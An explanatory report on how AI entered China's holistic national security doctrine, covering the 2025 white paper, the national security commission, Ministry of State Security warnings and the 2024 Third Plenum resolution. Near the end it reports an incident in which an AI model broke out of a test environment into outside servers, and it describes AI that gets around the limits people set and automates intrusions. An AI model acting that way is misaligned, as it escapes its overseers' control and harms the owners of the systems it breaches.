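# Artificial intelligence in China's holistic national security concept and the 2025 national security white paper

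## What is China's holistic national security concept, and how did AI enter it?

The holistic national security concept (*zongti guojia anquan guan*) is the Chinese Communist Party's doctrine for its security work. It treats security in politics, the economy, the military, culture, technology and a growing number of other fields as one task under Party leadership. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, introduced it in a speech on 15 April 2014. Official English translations use "holistic approach" and "holistic view", while other translators write "overall national security outlook" or "comprehensive". CGTN's *President Xi Jinping's remarks on national security* (2026), which the state broadcaster published on the speech's twelfth anniversary, still describes the doctrine as "fundamental guidance for national security work in the new era".

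The concept now covers twenty fields, including AI. Xi's original list had eleven and did not include AI. The doctrine's ranking of its aims, and the fields added to the list alongside AI, provide some initial evidence of what the leadership wants from AI oversight.

### The speech of 15 April 2014

In November 2013 the Central Committee, the Party's leading assembly, decided at its Third Plenum (the third full session of its five-year term) to create a national security commission. Xi said at the time that China faced foreign pressure on its sovereignty and development interests and domestic pressure on political security and social stability, and that its existing security system could not cope with both. Lanzhou University (2025) reprinted his remarks for its Party study groups. Xi chaired the first meeting of the new body, the Central National Security Commission (CNSC), on 15 April 2014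 and set out the holistic national security concept there.

The official English text, Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), gives the main points of the speech in little more than a page. Xi argued that China's security problems covered more subjects and a longer time scale than ever before, and that their internal and external causes were more intertwined than ever. He then ranked the parts of security by role. People's security is the purpose (*zongzhi*), political security is the foundation, or more literally the root (*genben*), and economic security is the basis (*jichu*). Military, cultural and social security are guarantees, and international security gives outside support.

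Officials also have to weigh five pairs together: external and internal security, territory and people, traditional and non-traditional threats, development and security, and China's own security and the world's. "Non-traditional" here means roughly everything apart from political and military threats, from epidemics to transnational crime. The pair of development and security has since become more important than the other four. Fu Xiaoqiang, a vice-president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, traces its rise in *总体国家安全观的理论建构、实践探索与世界意义* (2024), an article on the doctrine's first decade. The pair began as one item in the 2014 speech and became a principle that governs the whole doctrine. In October 2020 the Central Committee wrote it into the guidelines for the next five-year plan. Because the doctrine counts development as the foundation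 of security, restraint is not the default safe choice for a technology such as AI.

According to Fu, the ranking has changed only once in ten years, when the Central Committee added technology to the guarantees in October 2019, between the military and culture. Technology was therefore part of the doctrine's core formula two years before the leadership spoke publicly of "AI security".

### People's security and political security

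The fullest official definitions are in the May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). It includes the population's lives, health, property and other lawful rights under people's security. It then covers homicide rates, food and drug inspections, epidemics, floods, and the 21,800 workplace accidents recorded in 2024.

Political security is defined more narrowly. In the official English, its key is "the security of state power and political systems", and for China "it is vital to ensure the CPC's governing status" and to maintain the socialist system. The Chinese sentence, translated closely, is blunter and calls the Communist Party's *leadership and* governing status, together with the socialist system, the "most fundamental" matter in political security. The English drops the word "leadership" and turns "most fundamental" into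 "vital". A foreigner who read only the English could think political security meant something like constitutional stability, when the Chinese plainly means keeping the Party in power.

People's security is the purpose, but the white paper also calls political security the "lifeline" and puts it "in first place", which the English version translates as "the primary goal". The white paper denies that the two conflict, saying that the Party, the people and the country are "an inseparable whole" and that any attempt to set the people against the Party will fail. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, which Chen Yixin wrote in 2024 as minister of state security, attributes the same idea to Xi, who in April 2018 declared the "organic unity" of people's security, political security and the supremacy of national interests.

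This argument is circular. If the Party's interest and the people's interest coincide by definition, nobody can use the people's safety as a standard for judging the Party. The idea has more substance as a guide to administration, since most of the work under people's security (fire inspections, drug testing, flood relief) protects lives whether or not the Party's rule is at stake. An AI system that helped someone release a pathogen would threaten people's security in the plain sense of the words. The ranking alone therefore shows that officials start from protecting the regime, but not that Chinese AI oversight must be about that. According to the white paper, China plans security "in all other domains from the perspective of safeguarding political stability", and AI is one of those domains.

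### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety", which usually means freedom from accidents, and "security", which means protection against people who intend harm. Translators of the white paper had to choose between the two English words each time. They rendered *zhengzhi anquan* as "political security", *shipin yaopin anquan* as "food and drug safety", and *anquan shengchan*, literally "safe production", as "workplace safety". Translations of the same phrase can also differ. *Renmin anquan* is "the people's security" in the official English of the 2014 speech and "the people's safety" in 2025.

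"AI safety" and "AI security" are therefore the same phrase in Chinese, *rengong zhineng anquan*. In English, AI safety is mostly about accidents, misuse and loss of human control, while AI security is about attacks on models, theft of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or rivalry between states. A Chinese official who calls for *rengong zhineng anquan* may mean any or all of these.

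An English text that says China has made "AI security" a national priority suggests spies and censors, while one that says "AI safety" suggests common ground with Western researchers who worry about catastrophe. Either impression can be wrong, because the choice of term often reflects only the translator's preference. The surrounding sentences help to show what an official meant, but what later rules require companies to test for and what regulators punish are better evidence.

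### Laws, resolutions, white papers and standards

The documents that mention AI and *anquan* also differ greatly in legal force. The National People's Congress (China's legislature) or its Standing Committee passes laws, and the president promulgates them. Laws bind citizens, companies and state bodies. Rules issued by ministries and regulators, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), rank below laws. They bind the firms within their scope and usually carry penalties.

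A resolution of the Party's Central Committee binds Party organisations and members. Because Party members run the ministries, the courts and the legislature, a resolution works in practice as an order to the state to act, but courts do not fine companies under it. The commission that heard Xi's 2014 speech was set up under such a resolution.

The doctrine moved from a speech into law in little more than a year. Xi spoke in April 2014, and that December the legislature's Standing Committee took up a draft National Security Law. Li Shishi, head of the committee's legislative affairs commission, told members in the official explanation of the draft that it carried out the central leadership's instructions and the holistic concept (*关于《中华人民共和国国家安全法（草案）》的说明*, 2015). His account of why China needed the law repeats Xi's 2014 diagnosis almost word for word. The Standing Committee passed the *National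 Security Law* (2015) on 1 July 2015, and it took effect the same day. Its 84 articles set out tasks in eleven fields. Many of them assign duties to the state and place few restrictions on companies. For example, Article 15 commits the state to uphold the Party's leadership, and Article 16 commits it to protect citizens' lives and property.

Article 2 of the law defines national security as a condition in which state power, sovereignty, territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustainable development and other major interests are "relatively" free from danger and from internal or external threats, and the state is able to keep them so. Fu emphasizes the word "relatively", which he reads as an admission that no state can remove every risk.

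The State Council Information Office, which speaks for the government, publishes white papers to explain policy to audiences at home and abroad. They impose no duties on anyone. According to the preface of the 2025 white paper, the government published it to "articulate its innovative thinking on national security in full". A white paper is good evidence of the position the leadership wants to be seen to hold, but weaker evidence of what officials do.

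Technical standards are closer to engineering practice than laws are. TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity and AI security standards, produces documents far more detailed than any law. Most Chinese standards are recommendations, and a firm that ignores one breaks no law unless a binding rule refers to it. But regulators do measure firms against them, so a voluntary standard can constrain a firm more than a law that mostly lists general tasks.

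The Politburo, the Party's top body of about 25 leaders, approved a first national security strategy outline in January 2015 and a strategy for 2021 to 2025 in November 2021. Neither text is public. Outsiders rely on the short, carefully worded readouts that the state news agency Xinhua issues after such meetings. These readouts are often the earliest sign that a phrase has gained official standing.

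### From eleven fields to twenty

Xi's 2014 speech named eleven fields of security: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. Xi's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), an official translation of the speech, uses "homeland" where a later official translation uses "territorial", but the fields are the same.

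The clearest account of what came next is *全球安全倡议*, an article on China's Global Security Initiative by Yu Tiejun (2024), a professor of international relations at Peking University. Yu writes that the concept first gained five fields, and "information security" was renamed "network security", which official English often renders as "cyberspace". A second round added four more fields, including AI. Yu cites the *Study Outline on the Holistic National Security Concept*, a handbook that the Party's propaganda department and the CNSC's office compiled and published in April 2022.

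| Stage | Fields | Total |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource, nuclear | 11 |
| First expansion | Adds overseas interests, biosecurity, space, polar regions, deep sea; "information" becomes "network" | 16 |
| Second expansion, complete by April 2022 | Adds finance, food, AI, data | 20 |

The 2025 white paper lists the same twenty fields, with AI nineteenth, just before data. The order shows no obvious ranking apart from politics coming first. In the Chinese text, the list ends with "and many other fields", and the next clause says that the scope will keep adjusting as society develops.

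Because the list can always grow, it is open to the complaint that it makes everything a security matter. Official writers address this complaint. The white paper rejects "over-securitization" and the pursuit of absolute security, and Fu insists that the concept is comprehensive without being all-inclusive. Neither offers a test for what to leave out. Still, the list seems somewhat selective, since quantum technology, which the white paper mentions alongside AI and biotechnology, has no entry of its own.

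Being on the list has practical effects, though they vary by field. Chen writes that the leadership set up coordination mechanisms for "key areas", and he counts more than 20 specialised national security laws and over 110 other laws and regulations with security provisions. The *大中小学国家安全教育指导纲要* (2020), guidelines for teaching national security from primary school to university, direct educators to coordinate their material across the fields. The laws Chen names in 2024 include a Biosecurity Law and a Data Security Law, each matching a field added after 2014, but he names none for AI. The general national security law of 2015 also predates AI's addition to the list. AI's status as a field therefore rests on Party study texts and a white paper, which regulators cannot use to penalise a developer.

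### How AI reached the list

AI became part of China's national strategy some years before it became a field of national security. Xi discussed the holistic national security concept again at a meeting on national security work in February 2017. The technological concerns he raised there, as recorded in the second half of the English text, were about networks and did not include AI. They covered the protection of key information infrastructure, domestic core technologies for cybersecurity, early warning, and the safety of "big data".

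In July of that year the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. DigiChina's *Forum*, a specialist discussion hosted by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, describes the plan as setting ambitious targets for both the development and the governance of AI up to 2030. Governance was therefore on the agenda from the start, but as part of a plan to build an industry.

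On 31 October 2018, the Politburo held a study session on AI, one of the regular meetings at which outside experts brief the leadership. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the Xinhua report, the presenter was Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who sat on a committee that advised on the 2017 plan. The report's headline includes "healthy development", a stock phrase for growth that the state keeps orderly. The South China Morning Post summarised Xi's message as a call to develop, control and use AI to secure the country's future in the next industrial revolution. CCAS's *China-Internal*, a digest by an Indian research centre, reports that Xi presented faster AI development as a way of "winning the initiative in international technological competition". CCAS connected his remarks on a changing external environment with American limits on technology sales and investment.

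In these quotations, security mainly means not falling behind. The danger is lacking AI or depending on someone else's. The word "control" also appears, and could refer to controlling the technology's risks or to having command over its key components. The October 2019 decision to make technology one of the doctrine's guarantees fits the same outlook, since it treated technology as a whole as a source of national strength.

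The most important text for dating AI's entry is the readout of the Politburo meeting of 18 November 2021, which approved the National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025. In the readout, published by Xinhua as *中共中央政治局召开会议* (2021), the leadership follows a clause on Covid-19 control with a call for faster improvement of "governance capacity" in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security (*rengong zhineng anquan*). The word for "fields" is the same one used in the doctrine's list.

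The order of topics in the readout deserves a close look, because all three of the aims that people ascribe to China's AI oversight turn up in it, in separate places:

- Political security comes first. The leadership vows to defend the security of the regime, the system and ideology and to strike at infiltration and subversion.
- Self-reliance in science and technology follows after a passage on the economy, as a "strategic support" for security and development.
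- AI security comes later still, after social stability, industrial accidents, food and medicines, and directly after the pandemic.

The Chinese text lists AI with pathogens and network failures among the hazards that the state has to learn to manage. The verb in that passage is "improve", whereas the passage on subversion uses "strike". English-language coverage gave a narrower picture. The South China Morning Post quoted the lines on "regime security, institutional security and ideological security", and Xinhua's English report, *CPC leadership reviews documents on national security strategy* (2021), also stressed that political security had priority. A reader who knew only those passages would assume that AI had entered the strategy as a threat to Party rule.

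AI's position in the readout is weak evidence, and "governance" of the internet in China has always included control over what people may say there. The sentence in the readout that puts political security first also lists "new-type fields" as a priority, and AI presumably belongs among them. Still, the placement rules out the claim that AI entered the strategy solely as a political danger.

The date of AI's addition to the formal list can be narrowed to about five months. The Politburo was publicly calling AI a field of security by 18 November 2021, and Yu's citation of the *Study Outline* shows that AI was on the list with finance, food and data by April 2022. All four newcomers had appeared in the November readout, which suggests that the new strategy, or the drafting work behind it, produced the longer list. This is not certain, because the readout also named energy, minerals and key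 infrastructure, none of which were added. Party bodies also tend to settle their wording internally before they publish it, so the decision may be older than either text.

### What "AI security" covers

Official texts have tended to list AI security without defining it. The white paper gives political security its own paragraph, which identifies a core and a "most fundamental" element. Its list of security fields names AI without explaining it, as does the version of the list that Yu takes from the *Study Outline*.

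The nearest thing to a definition of AI security has to come from Article 2 of the National Security Law. Party study materials follow its pattern to define several other fields. Military security, for instance, means that the country is free from invasion and the threat of war and has the capacity to remain so. Applied to AI, the pattern leaves open the main question of what has to be free from danger. It could be the public, whom a malfunctioning or misused system might hurt; the Party's control over public opinion, which machine-written text might weaken; or China's AI industry, which depends on chips and software that foreign governments can withhold. The wording fits all three, and each calls for a different kind of oversight.

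Chen's 2024 article hints at how the security ministry classifies security issues. He lists AI and data among the non-traditional risks that China must now consider in addition to politics, the economy and defence. That category also includes epidemics and natural disasters, which supports reading AI as a hazard to the public. But Chen, too, calls political security the highest form of national security, and he treats technological self-reliance as a support for national security as a whole.

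## What do the Central National Security Commission and the security ministry do about AI?

The doctrine leaves open what AI security is supposed to protect, and the conduct of the two bodies closest to the doctrine is better evidence. The Central National Security Commission (CNSC), which coordinates security work for the Party, appears to have mentioned AI in public only once, in a few words in May 2023. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, discusses AI often, mainly as a tool of spies, hackers and hostile propagandists. Neither body writes the main rules that AI companies follow.

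### How the commission works

In his 2022 testimony to a US congressional commission, *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era*, Joel Wuthnow notes that the Third Plenum of November 2013 announced the Central National Security Commission (CNSC) in a passage on social governance. Many observers therefore expected it to focus on domestic affairs. In January 2014 the Politburo tasked it with deliberating, deciding and coordinating on national security, and made it answerable to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group.

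Xi chairs the commission. In 2023 his deputies were the premier, Li Qiang; the head of the legislature, Zhao Leji; and Cai Qi, who runs the Central Committee's General Office, the Party's administrative centre. According to the Asia Society's guide to the Party's security bodies, the director of the General Office also heads the CNSC's office, so Cai presumably manages the commission's daily business. The guide calls the CNSC "opaque even by Beijing's standards" and estimates that its members include about half the Politburo and most of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

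The CNSC's permanent office is probably its most important difference from the earlier leading group for national security, which dated from 2000, met ad hoc and had no permanent staff. Wuthnow wrote in China Brief's *A New Chinese National Security Bureaucracy Emerges* (2021) that the CNSC's staff came from civilian ministries and the military, and that Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, was reportedly the office's deputy head. The MSS, which sits under the commission, therefore also had a senior official in its office. It is unclear whether the current minister, Chen Yixin, inherited that post.

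Since early 2019 the Party has also had national security commissions in provinces, cities and counties. The local Party secretary chairs each one, and its office sits inside the Party committee's general office. Wuthnow first found that they met once or twice a year, and later revised this to two or three times. The CNSC seems to meet first, then the provinces, then the lower levels, with each meeting setting the agenda for the one below. In June 2021 the commission in the city of Wenzhou heard reports from the city's political and legal commission, its internet office and its health commission.

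A CNSC decision can reach a ministry in several ways:

- Party rules. Chen wrote in 2024 that the Party had issued regulations on its leadership of national security work and on the responsibilities of Party committees and Party groups. A Party group is the set of senior Party members who lead a ministry or other organisation. Its members answer to the Party for security in their own field, whatever the state's laws require of them.
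- Coordination mechanisms for particular fields, which bring the relevant departments together.
- Meetings, draft laws and shared information. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) described how the commission could call departments together, send legislation to the National People's Congress, and pass information from one department to another.

Chen adds that the CNSC works under a "chairman responsibility system", which in Party usage gives Xi the final say. The 2025 white paper has a section on strengthening the Party's "absolute leadership" over national security work.

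The commission still has limits. According to Carnegie, it would not replace the Central Military Commission or the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Party body that coordinates the MSS and the police. Wuthnow lists a "blurred division of labor" between the Party's commissions among the system's weaknesses. He also found that state departments continued to plan and carry out most of the work. Jiangxi province's 2020 plan for geological disasters, for instance, assigned the response to a command run by the emergency management office and did not mention the province's security commission.

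Much about the CNSC is secret, including its full membership, internal structure, staffing and way of reaching decisions. The Party does not usually announce the commission's meetings. Wuthnow inferred from the local calendar that the commission had held at least four plenary meetings between October 2017 and late 2021, of which the Party had publicised one. A claim that the CNSC has done nothing on a subject is therefore very hard to prove.

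### The meeting of 30 May 2023

The commission's only known statement on AI comes from the first meeting of its current term. According to Xinhua's English readout on the State Council's website, officials are to maintain political security, "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence", speed up work on a national system for monitoring and warning of security risks, promote the rule of law in security work, and strengthen security education.

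The Chinese wording, as reprinted in a 2023 bulletin of the Hebei Vocational College of Rail Transportation, runs three nouns together without punctuation, *wangluo shuju rengong zhineng*. The English version combines the first two as "network data". The phrase reads more naturally as networks, data and AI, since each is a separate field in the doctrine and the three had already appeared side by side in the Politburo's readout of November 2021. On that reading, the CNSC repeated an existing formula and said almost nothing new about AI.

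AI comes right after political security in the same sentence, but with a different verb. Officials are to "maintain" political security and to "raise the level" of governance for networks, data and AI. The sentence does not present AI as a threat to the regime, but it does not separate the two concerns either, so it is consistent with the view that the leadership regards AI chiefly as a political danger.

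The readout also contains the line that officials "must be prepared for worst-case and extreme scenarios", followed by a reference to high winds, choppy waters and dangerous storms. The line concerns the growing complexity and severity of national security problems in general, not catastrophic AI specifically, and comes two paragraphs before the mention of AI. Chen used the same storm imagery in 2024 to describe security risks as a whole.

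Press coverage made the meeting's connection to AI look closer than it was. The Associated Press (2023) led with the Party's warning about AI and noted that Western scientists and executives had issued a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI the same day. It also quoted the *Beijing Youth Daily* on the need to ensure the "safety, reliability and ability to control AI". That would have been a much more specific instruction, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include it.

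The commission adopted two documents that day, one on speeding up the risk monitoring and early-warning system and the other on strengthening national security education. Xinhua gave their titles but not their texts. An early-warning system could cover AI, and the education document supports the public campaigns that the MSS now runs. According to the readout, the commission also adopted other documents, and one of those may have dealt with AI, though Xinhua did not say so.

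### After 2023

Xi has spoken about AI several times since then, but in other settings. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, records that he stressed better domestic chips and software and called for AI laws, regulations and risk monitoring. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Xi himself had put AI on a list of twenty security fields, so he was probably objecting to American restrictions on technology sales.

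These speeches give more detail about AI than anything the CNSC has published. There appears to be no public record of the commission mentioning AI at a later meeting.

The Party also does not appear to have announced a successor to the national security strategy for 2021 to 2025. Chen described that strategy in 2024 as a way to plan security and economic development together, and its dates matched those of the five-year plan, so one would expect a new strategy for 2026 to 2030. The delay may mean little, because the Politburo approved the last strategy in November 2021, near the end of its first year, and the equivalent date for the new one would be November 2026. The leadership could also have approved a text without announcing it.

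The nearest substitutes are articles by the minister. StratNews Global reported that Chen used the Party journal *Study Times* to outline his ministry's work for 2026 to 2030. He called for a modern, politically loyal and technologically driven intelligence service. Such an article shows one ministry's intentions but does not bind the internet regulator or the science ministry.

### Who holds which power over AI

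Several bodies share responsibility for AI, and the national security ones deal less with ordinary AI companies than outsiders might expect.

| Body | Role in AI | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| CNSC | Declares AI security a priority and coordinates other bodies | Indirect, through Party organisations |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Party body, also chaired by Xi, that sets internet policy | Indirect, through the CAC, which serves as its office |
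| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most rules for AI services | Can order changes and suspend services |
| MSS | Investigates espionage and warns the public | Can inspect and penalise under the Counter-Espionage Law |
| Ministry of Public Security | Polices fraud, hacking and other crimes that use AI; supervises network security | Can investigate crimes and impose administrative penalties |
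| Ministry of Science and Technology | Supports research and oversees research ethics; serves as the office of the Party's science and technology commission | Mainly through research programmes and ethics review |

The 2023 rules for generative AI services show how these bodies work together. The CAC issued them with six other state bodies, including the science ministry and the Ministry of Public Security but not the MSS. The MSS's authority comes from laws on espionage and state secrets, so it deals with AI when a foreign intelligence service uses the technology or when someone leaks protected information through it.

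The Ministry of State Security is a poor guide to AI oversight as a whole because, as a counter-intelligence ministry, it will find espionage risks in any technology. Its warnings are more useful for showing which dangers the security leadership thinks the public should hear about and what it wants people to do about them.

### What the MSS warns about

The MSS opened an account on the messaging platform WeChat in 2023 and now publishes many of its warnings there. The most complete list of its concerns is in an article by Chen published on 13 September 2026. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, cites *China Cyberspace*, a magazine the CAC oversees, as its source. The six risks Chen names, together with two notices from earlier that summer, cover nearly every danger that people associate with AI, though in very unequal depth.

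The ministry's most practical advice is about espionage and data leaks. Chen's article describes foreign intelligence agencies that use automated web crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also blames Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products. Chen writes that open-source AI agents, programs that operate a computer on the user's behalf, can let outsiders take control of a device. One such agent, which Chinese users call "the lobster", became extremely popular in early 2026.

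In June 2026 the MSS published *"AI中转站"风险不容小觑*, a notice on "AI relay stations", which are cheap services that pass customers' requests to a choice of AI models. A machine-written summary, DoNews' *国家安全部警示：AI中转站存多重数据安全风险* (2026), lists the hazards as leaked and resold data, hidden back doors, weaker models than the customer paid for, and illegal transfers of data abroad. By this account, the notice also asked the public to report threats to national security by telephone and pointed to a joint government campaign against abuses in AI applications, in which other departments took part.

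**Cyberattack.** Chen describes this risk in more technical terms than the other five. He cites America's Claude Mythos, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, from OpenAI, as signs that AI has changed the balance between attack and defence. He writes that some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and carry out complex intrusions automatically. This lowers the skill and money an attacker needs, and he sees a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and banking networks. This risk comes closest of the six to technological catastrophe, but Chen treats it as a threat from foreign adversaries and does not mention accidents or Chinese models in this passage.

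**Deepfakes and ideological infiltration.** Chen lists this risk first. He begins with the scale of AI use, writing that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026 and that the models processed over 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Hostile forces, he writes, can use fake audio and video, machine-made articles and networks of automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He calls this "cognitive warfare" and a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security, and explicitly identifies Party rule as what is at risk.

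**Military use.** Chen argues that AI is changing the nature of war, and that whoever has the better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking will hold the initiative. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. A Hong Kong report on his article, HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, quotes him as saying that AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. The obvious response to that danger is to build more military AI rather than slow down.

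**Foreign restrictions and domestic governance.** Two of the six risks fall outside the usual categories. One is the attempt by "certain countries" to hold China back in the name of national security, using entity lists (official blacklists of foreign buyers), technology controls, monopolies over standards and closed software. The other is strain on social governance. Chen mentions opaque algorithms, manipulated training data, bias, misuse of personal information and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for an automated decision, most of which also concern European regulators. He concedes that laws and ethical rules often lag behind the technology.

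**Loss of control.** None of Chen's six headings is about AI escaping human control or being used to make biological weapons. The MSS had, however, addressed loss of control a month earlier in a WeChat post of 5 August, *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026; roughly, "Beware of AI 'acting on its own'"). The post discusses a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

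The post describes AI that can find flaws, plan an intrusion and get around the limits people set to finish a task. It warns that the consequences would be unthinkable if this spread to government, finance or energy. It blames closed models in particular, because users cannot inspect what the models are doing. It also stresses that investigators used a Chinese open-source model to analyse the attack.

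The post's advice is much narrower than the risks it describes. The MSS advises readers to avoid unfamiliar foreign AI tools, not to share their identity and bank card numbers, and to give AI applications as few permissions as possible. It also tells them to rely on official announcements for news about policy, social controversies and public safety, and tells officials never to enter secrets into an online tool. Limiting permissions makes sense against an unreliable agent. The rest is standard MSS advice on leaks and rumours, and would do nothing to stop a model from escaping a laboratory. The post has no guidance for developers on testing, containment or shutting a system down. This is surely partly because it was written for ordinary phone users, and the MSS does not supervise developers anyway.

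### How Chen's view of AI has changed

AI has taken up a growing share of the minister's published writing. He mentioned it only in passing in his April 2024 article for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. At the time, he set his ministry five struggles, against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage, and none was specifically about technology. He included self-reliance in key technologies in the struggle against hegemony, as a response to foreign pressure.

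Two years later, in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), also for *Qiushi*, Chen added a sixth struggle, against "blockades". He now described great-power competition in technology as "close-quarters combat", gave AI as a leading example, and pointed to its use in the Iran conflict. By September he had written a whole article about AI.

That article supports developing AI. In David Cowhig's translation of its opening, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and a strategic industry that belongs in the national development plan. He treats innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. He urges self-reliance, state mobilisation of resources and wide application of AI before he names any risks. HK01 reports that his remedies begin with Party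 leadership and also include better risk warning, a platform for supervising AI security, and regular safety guidance for companies and government departments.

The ministry also wants to use AI. Chen's 2024 article called for huge stores of data, powerful computing and advanced algorithms to improve national security work. This gives the MSS a reason to favour rapid progress by Chinese developers, since it will presumably be one of their customers.

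Besides Chen's writings, another outlet for the security ministry's thinking is Fu Xiaoqiang's think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which researchers abroad generally regard as affiliated with the MSS. Fu's account of the doctrine is more measured than Chen's. CICIR advises and publishes but has no authority over AI companies.

The warnings give some support to each of the three explanations for China's AI oversight. Those about deepfakes concern Party rule, those about foreign technology controls concern self-reliance, and those about automated cyberattacks come close to a concern about catastrophe. But much of the material, especially on leaks and spying, is ordinary counter-intelligence that any large state does, and it would be much the same whichever explanation was right.

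### Does the commission direct AI policy?

Public evidence suggests that the CNSC decides how much priority AI gets and leaves the content of policy to others. Its one known contribution is a phrase calling for better governance, with no detail on what that would involve. The CNSC meeting also did not start the CAC's work on generative AI rules. The CAC published its draft in April 2023, a month before the meeting, and issued the final version in July.

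The argument that the commission has a stronger role rests mainly on secrecy and on Xi's position. The commission may have discussed AI before April 2023 or issued confidential instructions since, and its mandate includes making decisions. Xi chairs both this commission and the cyberspace commission, so he can settle a question in one and carry it out through the other without any public sign of where the decision was made. Which commission is in charge may therefore matter little.

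Still, Xi's control over both bodies does not show that security officials shape the rules. Showing that would take more specific evidence, such as an AI regulation that cites a CNSC decision, or a requirement that the MSS proposed and the CAC then adopted. Chen's supervision platform could provide such evidence. If the MSS runs it, or receives the reports companies file there, the ministry will have moved from warning about AI to supervising it.

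## What did the Third Plenum decide about AI in July 2024?

In July 2024 the Central Committee ordered a supervision system for AI safety. The order is twelve Chinese characters long and comes at the end of a paragraph about disasters, industrial accidents, food and medicines. A separate sentence, in a chapter on culture, calls for better ways to develop and manage generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and video. The Central Committee explained neither sentence, so much of the debate about what it meant has depended on where the two sentences appear and on a study guide from two Party publishers.

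### Whom the resolution binds

The Central Committee customarily devotes its Third Plenum to economic reform. The best-known one, in 1978, began the policy of "Reform and Opening Up". The 2024 session met in Beijing from 15 to 18 July. Xi explained the draft resolution to the 199 full and 165 alternate members who attended, according to the communiqué, which Southwest Jiaotong University's *9月主题党日学习材料* (2024) reprints for the university's Party members.

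The official English text, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), has 60 articles. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise's selection of the technology passages for the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the number of reform measures at 300 and describes them as high-level priorities rather than specific targets or policies.

Like any Central Committee resolution, this one directs Party organisations, not companies. Article 57 makes Party committees at every level, and the Party groups leading ministries, responsible for carrying out the reforms. Article 60 requires departments to agree on tasks and timelines, put one department in charge of each reform, and accept inspections of the results. Article 3 sets a 2029 deadline for the whole programme. Under Article 4, officials should turn successful reforms into law "in a timely manner".

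The resolution of 18 July 2024 did not immediately change anything for AI developers. It gave officials about five years to create a supervision system, but it did not name the department in charge, define the system's scope or mention penalties. A national AI law would be one obvious way to create the system, and legal scholars had already drafted two versions, both with provisions on the most advanced models. But Kwan Yee Ng, a specialist in Chinese AI governance, reported in a talk later that year, *AI Policy in China*, that a senior official of the National People's Congress seemed to prefer using existing regulations flexibly and running local trials to passing a national law immediately.

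AI also appears in two passages about growth and cooperation. Article 8 includes it among the strategic industries for which the state will improve "policy and governance systems for promoting the development" of the sector. "Governance" here means helping an industry grow, although the English word tends to suggest restraint. The other passage, on the Belt and Road programme of overseas investment, lists AI among the subjects for multilateral cooperation.

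### Article 40: generative AI and public opinion

The sentence on generative AI reads 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制, or in the official English, "We will improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence." It directly follows a sentence on the "integrated management of media communication and online public opinion". The rest of Article 40 covers law-based governance of the internet and the protection of minors online.

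The provision on generative AI appears in a chapter about culture in the Party's broad sense. The chapter begins with ideological work, including how officials should guide public opinion, then covers museums, theatre troupes and sport, and ends with China's efforts to get its own narratives across to foreigners. The drafters evidently thought of generative AI as a media technology whose output can shape opinion much as a newspaper or a social network does.

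This sentence in Article 40 is the resolution's clearest link between AI and political control, but its wording is neutral. It puts development before management and describes no threat. The verb *wanshan* ("improve") implies that the mechanisms already existed, and the internet regulator and six other bodies had indeed issued rules for generative AI services a year earlier. Under Article 40, the officials in charge of online content were mostly to continue their existing work.

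### Article 51: AI among public hazards

Article 51 of the plenum's decision, in chapter XIII on national security, ends with the sentence 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度. In the official English translation, the Party will improve cybersecurity and "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

The verb for AI here is *jianli* (establish) instead of *wanshan* (improve). *Wanshan* would have been the natural choice again if the Central Committee had been thinking only of the existing rules on generative AI. The drafters probably wanted something new, although that could be a wider version of those rules. *Jianguan* combines supervision and regulation, and *zhidu* can mean one system or several, since Chinese nouns have no plural.

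Article 51 is headed "Improving the public security governance mechanisms". "Public security" here translates *gonggong anquan*, which usually means public safety. The English phrase can suggest police work, but the Chinese term for the police is *gong'an*. The article covers emergency response, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological risks, cybersecurity and AI.

The other articles in the chapter have quite different subjects, as the extract that the CPC Central Committee published through Xinhua shows:

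- Article 50 concerns the national security system proper: coordination between departments, laws, strategy, policy, and the monitoring of risks. It treats science and technology as a means of protecting national security and does not mention AI.
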